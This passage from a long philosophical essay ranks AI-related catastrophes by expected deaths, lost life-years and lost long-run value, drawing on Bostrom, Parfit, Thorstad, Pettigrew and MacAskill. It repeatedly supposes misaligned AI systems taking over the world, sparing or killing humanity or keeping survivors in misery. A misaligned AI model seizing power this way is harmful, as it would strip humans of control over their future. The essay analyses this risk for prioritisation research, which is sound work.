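The death toll of a takeover barely affects the loss on this measure. The average loss would be 13.6 years if a takeover killed nobody and 14.0 years if it killed everyone. The answer to the disputed question of whether AI systems would spare people can double the number of expected deaths, but it changes the average loss by less than 2 percent. Whether the AIs would share their medicine matters more. If they cared enough about people to keep them alive for 1,400 years, the loss would halve. The loss could also be far more than 14 years if the AIs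 kept survivors in misery for centuries, leaving them worse off than the dead.

Assuming that good AI arrives in time for everyone probably raises the pandemic's estimated harm relative to takeover's. If there were only an even chance of this, each pandemic victim would lose an average of 720 years instead of 1,400, and the pandemic's figure would be 7.2 years per person. The takeover figure might fall much less, because takeover requires very capable AI, and good medicine is more likely to be close in a world where somebody has built such AI. If the takeover figure stayed at 13.8, takeover would rank well ahead.

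Discounting has the opposite effect. At 3 percent a year, the loss from takeover falls to about 72 percent of the loss from the pandemic, and the war ranks slightly above the seizure of power instead of below it. Assuming diminishing value without discounting leaves the order unchanged, and so does using 770 years instead of 1,400.

### The same benefits make delay costly

If good AI would give people centuries of life, everyone who dies while waiting for it loses those centuries. Bostrom models this by assuming that safety research reduces the risk of a fatal launch by a fixed fraction each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

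(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

The death rates m₀ and m₁ are the same as before, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current level each year, the best plan is to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32 percent. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, it is better to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little. If it falls by 50 percent a year, the best plan is to wait four years.

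Setting m₀, the constant death rate, at 2.5 percent gives the right average of 40 years, but it also implies that 200 million of the world's 8 billion people die every year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent. Most people now alive are young and unlikely to die soon, so the model overstates deaths in the first years of waiting by a factor of about three. With the actual death rate and safety progress of 5 percent a year, the risk at which to launch falls from 32 percent to about 12 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, the wait would be up to 28 years instead of nine, though somewhat shorter because today's population will age. The paper's more elaborate models start from the same 2.5 percent. The go/no-go threshold of 97 percent is unaffected, because it depends only on the averages.

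Even with the lower death rate, delay is expensive. In the running example, putting off good AI by a year costs the average person about 10 years of expected life:

(0.78% × 1,400) − 1 ≈ 9.9 years

(The 1 is the extra year of ordinary life that people have before the benefits arrive.) Removing the whole risk of takeover is worth 13.8 years. A pause that did this would benefit people alive today on balance only if it lasted less than about 17 months. If the probability of takeover were 10 percent instead of 1 percent, the limit would be about 14 years. Counting lost benefits makes takeover a more serious risk for people alive today, but it also weakens the case for long pauses. Someone who used the 13.8 years to argue for an indefinite ban would be counting the benefits lost through takeover and ignoring those lost through the ban.

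Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters a great deal. Before anyone has a system capable of general human-level work, safety researchers have to study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test the actual system and use it in their research, so the risk may fall quickly for some months and then more slowly. In most of the cases he models, the best plan is therefore to build such a system fairly fast and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it widely. He also models safety tests after which a system may need more work. These tests shorten the wait for systems that keep passing and lengthen it for those that keep failing.

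*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a forum post by wolajacy (2026), uses the lost benefits to argue against any pause. According to the post, AI progress depends on enormous investment, and a pause would scare investors away. Progress would then depend on the slow improvement of computer chips, and superintelligence might never arrive. If a pause turned into decades without progress, most people now alive would miss the benefits. But the argument depends on that prediction being right. In the running example, the average person would lose about five years from a six-month pause after which investment resumed, and the pause would be worthwhile if it removed about 36 percent of the takeover risk.

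Medicine could also stop ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would justify much longer waits, because people could survive to see a safer launch. Some readers objected that the paper treats such a breakthrough as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Its likelihood matters because the lost benefits in the running example can be credited to AI only if nothing else would provide them. Bostrom replied that longevity research has progressed slowly so far, but agreed that faster progress would be a good way to reduce what people lose by waiting.

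### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it?

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk in the model can also represent the share of humanity that dies, not only the probability that everyone does. One reader saw a problem with this, because the model then gives the same value to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people while the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children.

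Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. The certain deaths would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which matters to egalitarians even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. These are fair reasons to treat the two deals differently, but they do not address the point about later generations, which the paper deliberately sets aside.

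A small concern for future generations can considerably change the launch date the model recommends. With Bostrom's original death rate, a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, launching after nine years gives people alive today an average of 774 years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall from 32 to 16 percent.

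People alive today have different interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that the model assumes for everyone after a successful launch. For now, they lose almost nothing by waiting, so they should want to wait as long as safety keeps improving. If safety improves by 5 percent a year, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should want to launch at any risk below about 66 percent. A launch date that suits the average person would impose a large risk on the 20-year-old to save the person more likely to die soon.

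Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks it favours an earlier launch. On *prioritarian* views, which give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, the old, the sick and the poor count for more, and they generally have the least to lose and the least time to wait. The argument is weaker if one counts those who die young as the worst off, because a 20-year-old killed by a failed launch has had far less life than an 80-year-old who dies waiting for a safe one.

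Olle Häggström, the critic of the terms "near-term" and "long-term", objects to the whole exercise in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He finds it strange that an author known for writing about the far future focuses exclusively on existing people. He also objects that the model counts people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and would not answer 20 percent or even 1 percent. Many also want humanity to continue after they die, and a calculation of their own remaining years leaves that out.

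Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. Grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren might want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so the effects roughly cancel out. Replying to readers who raised objections like Häggström's, he said he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, or one voice in a "moral parliament", and that what each part implies is worth working out.

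Häggström expects this kind of defence and objects that it lets the author give readers a case for speed while saying that he only followed one perspective to its conclusion. Some evidence supports this complaint. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and adds that a planned analysis counting future generations "might never get done". When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Häggström's worst fear is that policymakers will take the paper literally.

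Häggström's other main objection is that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, though he doesn't insist on unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. The comparison with surgery seems to support him, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that would clearly lengthen the patient's life. Bostrom answered a similar point by saying that patients still need to know the odds before they decide, and that one can work out how a launch would affect people's interests without settling who should make the decision. Both can be right, because a lack of consent could make a launch wrong even at a low risk without changing how many years people would lose in a takeover or a pandemic, whether or not they survived it.

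## Counting the whole future: extinction compared with 99 percent mortality

For someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today, killing everyone is barely worse than killing 99 percent of them. Derek Parfit thought it was enormously worse. His 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* compares three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

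Parfit asked which is the greater loss, going from peace to 99 percent mortality or from 99 to 100 percent. He expected most people to choose the first step, which includes nearly all the deaths, but he thought the second was "very much greater". Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, quote his reason, which is that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so extinction could cut off nearly all of its history.

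In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) works this out in years of life. Suppose 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and the 80 million survivors of the smaller war would need a thousand years to rebuild. The smaller war then eliminates just under 8 trillion years of life. Extinction eliminates about 10 billion billion, more than a million times as many.

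### The argument in four premises

Parfit's conclusion follows from four premises:

1. After a catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people, the survivors would eventually recover.
2. If humanity survives, the future could contain vastly more people than are alive now.
3. On the whole, their lives would be good.
4. More good lives make the world better.

The fourth premise is false on person-affecting views. If only deaths count, the step from peace to 99 percent mortality is 99 times as large as the step from 99 percent mortality to extinction. The third premise still matters on asymmetric views, because bad future lives count against survival.

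Parfit was not certain of the third premise. In his later work he asked whether the good in human history will outweigh the suffering. Mogensen describes the discussion as brief and inconclusive, but leaning towards yes. Parfit also had a reason to fear extinction that doesn't depend on the fourth premise. Coghlan explains in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?* that Parfit expected great progress in moral philosophy, which he thought religious assumptions had held back. Extinction would end that progress, along with science and art, regardless of how many happy people would otherwise have lived.

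Bostrom's version of the argument adds probabilities. As Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recounts, Bostrom imagines a billion people at a time living on Earth for another billion years. If each lives for 100 years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives

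Bostrom calls these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and digital minds. If the argument works, preventing extinction has astronomical value, and even slightly reducing the risk can do more good than almost anything else a person could do.

### What people think about the two steps

Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said which step was larger, from no catastrophe to 80 percent deaths or from 80 percent deaths to extinction. In the basic version of the British study, 213 of 257 people gave that ranking, and only 50 of the 213 chose the step to extinction.

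Other participants read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, including the possibility of recovery. The last told them that, if humanity survived, it would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

The main samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. Schubert and colleagues also asked 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows, among participants who gave the expected ranking, the share who saw extinction as the larger step.

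| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was right about the general public. Schubert and colleagues replaced his 99 percent with 80 percent to make recovery more plausible, which also raised the share of humanity killed in the step to extinction from 1 to 20 percent. With his original numbers, an even smaller share of people would probably have judged that step to be the greater difference.

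Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless prompted to consider them. Most of the results fit this, although the sterilisation version's effect in the United States was small enough to be due to chance. It is less clear that people accept the fourth premise once they think about it. The version with a very good future more or less builds in the first three premises, yet about a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans still thought the first step was larger. Participants given that version were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some of those who chose extinction may have cared more about that than about the number of happy lives.

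More recent surveys also suggest that most people give extinction less priority than Bostrom's argument would. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two thirds of Americans and 70 percent of Chinese participants thought extinction within 100 years would be bad. Most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad. The median American put the probability of extinction this century at 5 percent, but said it would have to be 30 percent for prevention to be society's top priority.

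### Ranking the four sources by extinction alone

If the future is as large as Bostrom assumes, almost all of the loss from a catastrophe comes from the chance that it causes extinction. The simplest longtermist score is therefore the probability of extinction from each source. It leaves out futures in which humans survive but things stay bad, and it assumes that nothing of value replaces humanity. In the running example, it gives this ranking:

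| Source | Probability × chance of extinction | Probability of extinction | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 1% × 25% | 0.25% | 95.8% |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 10% × 0.1% | 0.01% | 3.8% |
| AI-triggered war | 1% × 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.4% |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | 2% × 0% | 0% | 0% |

Takeover gets nearly all the weight because it is the only source that often kills everyone when it happens. The pandemic is ten times as likely to happen, but a takeover is 250 times as likely to cause extinction if it does. Takeover would still rank first at a probability of only 0.05 percent, whereas to rank first by expected deaths it needs a probability above 2 percent.

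With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the pandemic's 0.01 percent chance of causing extinction amounts to an expected loss of a trillion lives. The pandemic's 80 million expected deaths are less than a ten-thousandth of that. By this measure, a pandemic that kills a billion people and one that kills a thousand are almost equally bad if neither has any chance of killing everyone.

The ranking therefore depends heavily on the chance of extinction in each profile, which is one of the hardest numbers to estimate. The pandemic would score as high as takeover if 2.5 percent of such pandemics caused extinction, instead of 0.1 percent. The superforecasters' medians in the 2022 tournament suggest about 1.25 percent, which would give the pandemic half of takeover's score. The biorisk experts' medians suggest about a third, which would give the pandemic a far higher score than takeover. Takeover's score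 would fall to the pandemic's if only 1 percent of takeovers killed everyone, so the dispute about whether AI systems would spare people matters much more here than it did for lost years of life.

### If the risk stays high, the future is short

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the second premise. In *High risk, low reward*, he notes that many people who think preventing extinction has astronomical value also think the risk is very high. Toby Ord, for instance, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. But if the risk is about that high in every century, humanity probably doesn't have a long future to lose.

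Suppose the risk of extinction is r per century. The chance of surviving one more century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of further centuries is the sum of these chances:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r

At 20 percent per century, this is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is 999. Bostrom's calculation assumes ten million.

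In this model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whatever the value of r. Surviving this century is worth 1 ÷ r centuries, counting this one and the expected later ones, and halving the risk raises the chance of survival by r ÷ 2. The product is always one half. Cutting the risk from 20 to 10 percent is therefore worth the same as cutting it from 2 to 1 percent, and removing this century's risk completely is worth one century of human life. A century of human life is worth a lot, but a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing it may be worth less than lifting a few people out of poverty.

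Thorstad also thinks Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point sounds much smaller than it is. The risk per century would have to be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20 percent, for humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years.

The same correction changes estimates of cost-effectiveness. Thorstad re-examines Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's calculation for a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would reduce extinction risk from pathogens by 1 percent of its current level. On their most favourable assumptions, the programme saves a year of life for about 13 cents. The cost rises to $50 if the total risk from all causes is 20 percent per century, and to $250 if, in addition, the programme lowers the risk only in this century. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

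This is a strong objection to the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value. It affects the ranking of the four sources much less, because extinction eliminates the same future whichever source causes it. The next table adds expected deaths to the expected loss of future lives, counting each life that never begins as one death. It assumes that each future century would contain 10 billion lives of 100 years.

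| Source | Deaths only | Including future lives, at 20% risk per century | Including future lives, at 0.1% risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 40 million | 140 million | 25 billion |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 80 million | 84 million | 1.1 billion |
| AI-triggered war | 16 million | 16.4 million | 116 million |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | 1.6 million | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |

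Takeover ranks first at both levels of risk, but it is 23 times as bad as the pandemic at 0.1 percent and less than twice as bad at 20 percent. The pandemic would rank first only if the risk were above about 37 percent per century, because the future would then contain fewer than 17 billion more lives. Someone can therefore accept Thorstad's objection and still rank takeover first, but they would also have to care a great deal about deaths among people alive today, because those deaths would no longer be negligible compared with the loss of future lives.

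### Will the risk fall?

Longtermists usually reply that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, technology has given us the power to destroy ourselves before we have learned to control it, but the risk will drop once we do. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards. *High risk, low reward* then values cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent at 16 centuries of human life. (One passage gives 160, but that is the figure for a later risk of 0.01 percent.) If the risk stayed at 20 percent in every later century, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century.

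This reply works only if the dangerous period is short. The value falls from 16 centuries to 2.8 if the period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

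Parfit thought our descendants could end the risk by spreading through the galaxy. Thorstad accepts that this would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. A few colonists on Mars could probably do little to stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argues instead that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the main risks come from new technology, and that it assumes societies divide their resources in the best possible way.

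Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage the other risks. Such control would have dangers of its own. But if well-aligned AI would make later centuries safe, an AI takeover this century would destroy a very long future, and the estimate of four centuries would be far too low.

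It isn't necessary to be confident that the risk will fall. Someone who gives a 90 percent chance to a permanent risk of 20 percent per century and a 10 percent chance to a permanent risk of 0.1 percent should expect:

(0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 999) ≈ 104 centuries

Nearly all of this comes from the small chance of a safe world. Thorstad's objection is therefore most damaging for people who are almost certain that the risk will stay high.

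### An argument from risk aversion

Pettigrew accepts, for the sake of argument, that more good lives make the world better, but questions the rule of weighting each outcome's value by its probability. Suppose a birdwatcher can visit one reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher average, but it seems reasonable to choose the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows this choice by giving worse outcomes more weight, and better ones less, than their probabilities alone would.

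Pettigrew applies the theory to four possible futures. Humanity could have a long happy future (a one-in-a-million chance), have a long miserable one (one in a billion) or go extinct early (one in a thousand). Otherwise, its future is decent but much less valuable than the long happy one. The long miserable future is as bad as the long happy one is good. Pettigrew also assumes that a donation to prevent extinction makes both long futures more likely, but adds three times as much to the chance of the happy one.

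On the usual expected-value calculation, people should make the donation. But suppose a donor is risk-averse enough to prefer saving 36 species for certain to an even chance of saving 100. Buchak's theory can represent roughly this attitude in one way by taking the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome and raising it to the power 1.5. The happy future's weight then falls from one in a million to one in a billion, while the miserable future's weight rises to 1.5 in a billion. With these weights, the donation does more harm than good, and it would be better to support an organisation that works for a painless end to humanity.

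Pettigrew doesn't claim to have a definitive case for hastening extinction, and the result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure. With the same risk aversion and the same changes in probability, preventing extinction becomes the best choice if the initial chance of a long happy future is above about 36 percent. Many longtermists who think humanity will become safe after this century would probably put the chance at least that high. Pettigrew also acknowledges that the case for preventing extinction would be stronger if art and science made a happy future better but their absence didn't make a miserable future worse.

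Another objection is that risk-averse choices can together produce a worse outcome than risky ones would. Suppose the birdwatcher will make a second trip. This time, one reserve is certain to have 49 species, and the other has 100 if the migration has started and none if it hasn't. On the first trip, the risky reserve has 100 species only if the migration has *not* started. Choosing the safe reserve both times gives her 98 species, but choosing the risky one both times guarantees 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, she can plan for them together and take both risks.

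Pettigrew goes further, arguing that even people who like risk should act cautiously when their choices could harm others. A mountaineer roped to seven companions, three of whom want to turn back, should probably turn back even if the other four would go on. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) dispute whether we need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account. They add that the non-identity problem weakens the case for considering the attitudes of future people, whose existence depends on what we choose.

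Even if Pettigrew is wrong about extinction, a risk-averse longtermist should probably care less about the extinction-only ranking. Such a person needs to know whether an AI takeover or a seizure of power could lead to vast suffering, and the extinction-only ranking scores a seizure of power at zero.

### Could humanity recover from losing 99 percent of people?

The first premise is an empirical claim about events that have never happened. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* reports an estimate by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez that humanity would be about 90 to 97 percent likely to recover even if a nuclear winter killed between 90 and 99.99 percent of people. The survivors would live in many separate groups, so a problem that wiped out one might spare the others. Rodriguez calls her related analysis of whether a collapse would lead directly to extinction "a first step".

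If the estimate is right, a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of people would eliminate 3 to 10 percent of the future on average. Extinction is still at least ten times as bad, so Parfit's conclusion still holds. But the smaller catastrophe is no longer negligible for a longtermist, because a 10 percent chance of it would be as bad as a 0.3 to 1 percent chance of extinction. That is more than the 0.25 percent chance from takeover in the running example.

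Others are less optimistic. A forum post on *irrecoverable collapse* draws on work by two pairs of economists, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, and Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, to argue that populations don't automatically grow back as fast as they grew in recent centuries. *Population After a Catastrophe* concludes for similar reasons that avoiding such disasters should rank alongside avoiding existential ones. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Proving that would require evidence that something would keep preventing the survivors from rebuilding.

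A slow recovery can undermine Parfit's conclusion if the risk of extinction is high. Suppose the survivors take a thousand years to rebuild, as in Pettigrew's calculation, and face a 20 percent risk of extinction each century. They have only an 11 percent chance of completing the recovery, because 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. Most of the expected future is therefore lost when the first 99 percent of people die, and the step from peace to 99 percent mortality is about nine times as large as the step from there to extinction. If the risk is 0.1 percent per century, the survivors would almost certainly recover, and the step to extinction is about 90 times as large as the first step. For a thousand-year recovery, the two steps are equal at a risk of about 6 percent per century.

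Survivors could also rebuild a much worse world. Beard and Kaczmarek imagine a war that kills 99 percent of people, after which the survivors' descendants continue for millions of years with lives barely worth living. They argue that on Parfit's later views, which give special importance to the best things in life, this war would be a greater loss than extinction, even though extinction would prevent an enormous number of lives.

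The pandemic in the running example ranks far behind extinction from takeover in long-term loss largely because of the assumption that civilisation recovers whenever anyone survives. The pandemic kills only a tenth of humanity on average, but if it had a 2.4 percent chance of causing a permanent collapse as bad as extinction, on top of its 0.1 percent chance of extinction, its long-term loss would equal that of extinction from takeover.

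Recovery is also much harder if the cause of the catastrophe is still there. After a nuclear war, the survivors would face cold, hunger and ruined cities, but there might be no enemy left to stop them rebuilding. If AI systems killed 99 percent of people while taking over, the survivors would have to rebuild in a world those systems controlled. A score that counts only extinction would record no loss to the long-term future, even if humans never regained any influence over it.

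## Counting futures that are fixed for the worse while humans survive

Misaligned AI systems that took power might let people live, much as humans conserve giant pandas, but decide for themselves what happens on Earth and beyond. A few people who seized power with AI's help might run the world by their own values for the next million years. Humans would survive in both cases, but the future could be worth a small fraction of what it might have been.

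The fourth number in each outcome profile, the share of long-run value lost, includes such futures. Multiplying it by the probability of the event changes the longtermist ranking:

| Source | Probability × share of long-run value lost | Expected loss | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 1% × 90% | 0.9% | 0.25% |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | 2% × 30% | 0.6% | 0% |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 10% × 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
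| AI-triggered war | 1% × 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The seizure of power moves from last place to second, and its expected loss is sixty times the pandemic's. Takeover still ranks first, but its expected loss is only one and a half times the seizure's. The order of these two depends on the 90 and 30 percent figures, which combine guesses about how long power would last with judgements about what makes a future good.

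The number of people a takeover would kill has very little effect on the expected loss of the future's value. If extinction destroys all of that value, takeovers with survivors must destroy about 87 percent of it for the average across all takeovers to be 90 percent. So if AI systems never killed everyone, the expected loss from takeover would fall only from 0.9 to 0.87 percent.

### Extinction and empty futures

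Extinction is also a poor measure because something else might take humanity's place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50 percent chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation, since Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos.

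If both probabilities are 50 percent, human extinction leaves our region empty in a quarter of cases (0.5 × 0.5). If the replacements would be as good as a human civilisation, extinction is a quarter as bad as it first seemed, and the pandemic's expected loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0025 percent.

Takeover is different because the AI systems would probably build a growing civilisation, whether or not they killed everyone. Takeover is therefore bad for the long-term future only if that civilisation would be worse than one that humans controlled. MacAskill expects most of his readers to think it would be. This is a judgement about how good the future would be rather than whether there will be one. Someone willing to make it has no obvious reason to refuse similar judgements about human regimes, such as whether the long-term future would go better if the United States rather than China came to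 dominate the world.

### Survival times flourishing

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), also by MacAskill, separates these two questions with a simple model:

expected value of the future = S × F

S, or *surviving*, is the probability that humanity avoids a near-worthless future this century. F, or *flourishing*, is how good we should expect the future to be if it does, as a share of the best feasible future. A supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

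MacAskill's illustration sets surviving at 80 percent and flourishing at 10 percent, so the future is worth 8 percent of the best feasible one. There are two ways to improve it:

- Removing all risk to survival adds (1 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.02.
- Making every surviving future as good as possible adds 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72.

The second gain is 36 times the first. Raising flourishing from 10 to just 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all risk to survival. The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs:

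| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain left in surviving | Gain left in flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend a flourishing score of 10 percent in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people on an unspoiled Earth, and argue that this society could still lose most of its potential through one mistake. It might treat conscious digital minds as property, stay small when a larger population would have been far better, or create vast numbers of blissful machines when friendship and knowledge are what matter. They suggest thinking of the future's value as a product of many such factors. If there were ten, a future that scored 80 percent on each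 would be worth only about 11 percent of the best one (0.8¹⁰).

Many people will reject one consequence of this view. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value through gambles, so a future worth 10 percent of the best is worse than an 11 percent chance of the best and an 89 percent chance of extinction soon. Someone who would choose a common-sense utopia over that gamble thinks the utopia is worth more than 11 percent of the best future. If flourishing is 50 percent instead of 10, and the chance of surviving is still 80 percent, then failing to flourish loses 4 times as much expected value as failing to survive, instead of 36 times.

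Most of the missing 72 points come from futures in which no catastrophe happens but people never aim for anything better, so the ratio also doesn't mean that a seizure of power is 36 times as bad as extinction. To rank risks, we compare each catastrophe with the future we would otherwise expect, which in MacAskill's illustration is worth 8 percent of the best. In the running example, removing the whole risk of a seizure of power would raise that value to about 8.05 percent.

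It is unclear whether AI takeover should count as a failure to survive or as survival with very little flourishing. *Introducing Better Futures* lists permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive. But the supplement says a takeover is very unlikely to lead to a future worth exactly zero, and it counts a future as near-worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. In the running example, takeover leaves a tenth of the value we would otherwise expect. If surviving futures are worth 10 percent of the best, a takeover future is worth 1 percent, ten times the cut-off, and would count as survival with very little flourishing. Classifying takeover this way changes the gap between the survival and flourishing problems, although the expected loss from takeover is still 0.9 percent.

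The supplement adds that a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. The averages are 10 and 20 percent, as before. But if we prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 percent chance that we live in the badly run world, because 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02) = 0.95. The future we saved is then worth 1.9 percent of the best future on average, about a fifth of the original 10 percent estimate.

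MacAskill uses this to argue that preventing extinction is less valuable than it seems. But the same point probably does little to move a seizure of power above a takeover in the ranking, because a world where somebody nearly became dictator is also unlikely to be well run.

### Are futures either near-worthless or near-best?

Bostrom proposed a rule for people who want to do as much good as possible, called *Maxipok*: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against it in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They split the effect of an action into two parts:

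change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if there isn't one. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. Under maxipok, only the first part counts.

Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce this to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less moral diversity, making the future 5 percent worse for as long as it lasts. Setting K₀ at 1, the change is:

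(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Maxipok recommends the world government, although it makes the future about 4 percent worse in expectation.

Maxipok would still be good advice if every likely future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we did could lead to anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim *Dichotomy* and consider three arguments for it.

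Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation would gradually find the best path. One reason to expect this is that selfish wants are limited. Once people are rich enough to have everything they want for themselves, even a weak wish to do good could determine how they use the rest. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants may have no limit, such as the wish to live for as long as possible. Others can be satisfied for one person but not for a whole society, such as the wish to be the richest person alive, which many people could compete over without end. People with moral goals can also have the wrong ones, and might use a galaxy's resources to build temples. A dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that could change their mind.

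Dichotomy could also be true if value has a low upper limit, because then almost any decent future would be close to that limit. But suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems far worse. Suppose one good solar system is nearly as good as things can get, while each additional system full of suffering makes things worse. With about 10²² star systems within reach, even a tiny chance of suffering filling them all would make human survival bad in expectation. That would be a reason to welcome extinction, contrary to Maxipok.

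The third argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any other likely use, so a future without it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. In support, more than half of respondents in one survey rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But few people would clearly choose three days of the best possible experience, followed by years of feeling nothing good or bad, over ten years as good as the best moments of their lives.

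Even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than others, different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If groups devoted to the best use held 30 percent of the resources, the future would reach about 30 percent of its potential, and someone who raised their share to 31 percent would improve it without preventing any catastrophe. This is the strongest of these arguments because it doesn't depend on which theory of value is right, although it assumes that the other groups mostly waste their resources rather than using them to cause suffering. If thousands of groups shared the resources, anyone alive today might also find it hard to change the overall split.

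MacAskill and Assadi add that someone unsure about all these theories should expect intermediate futures too. They accept that this would not follow if the theories that support Dichotomy also had far more value at stake.

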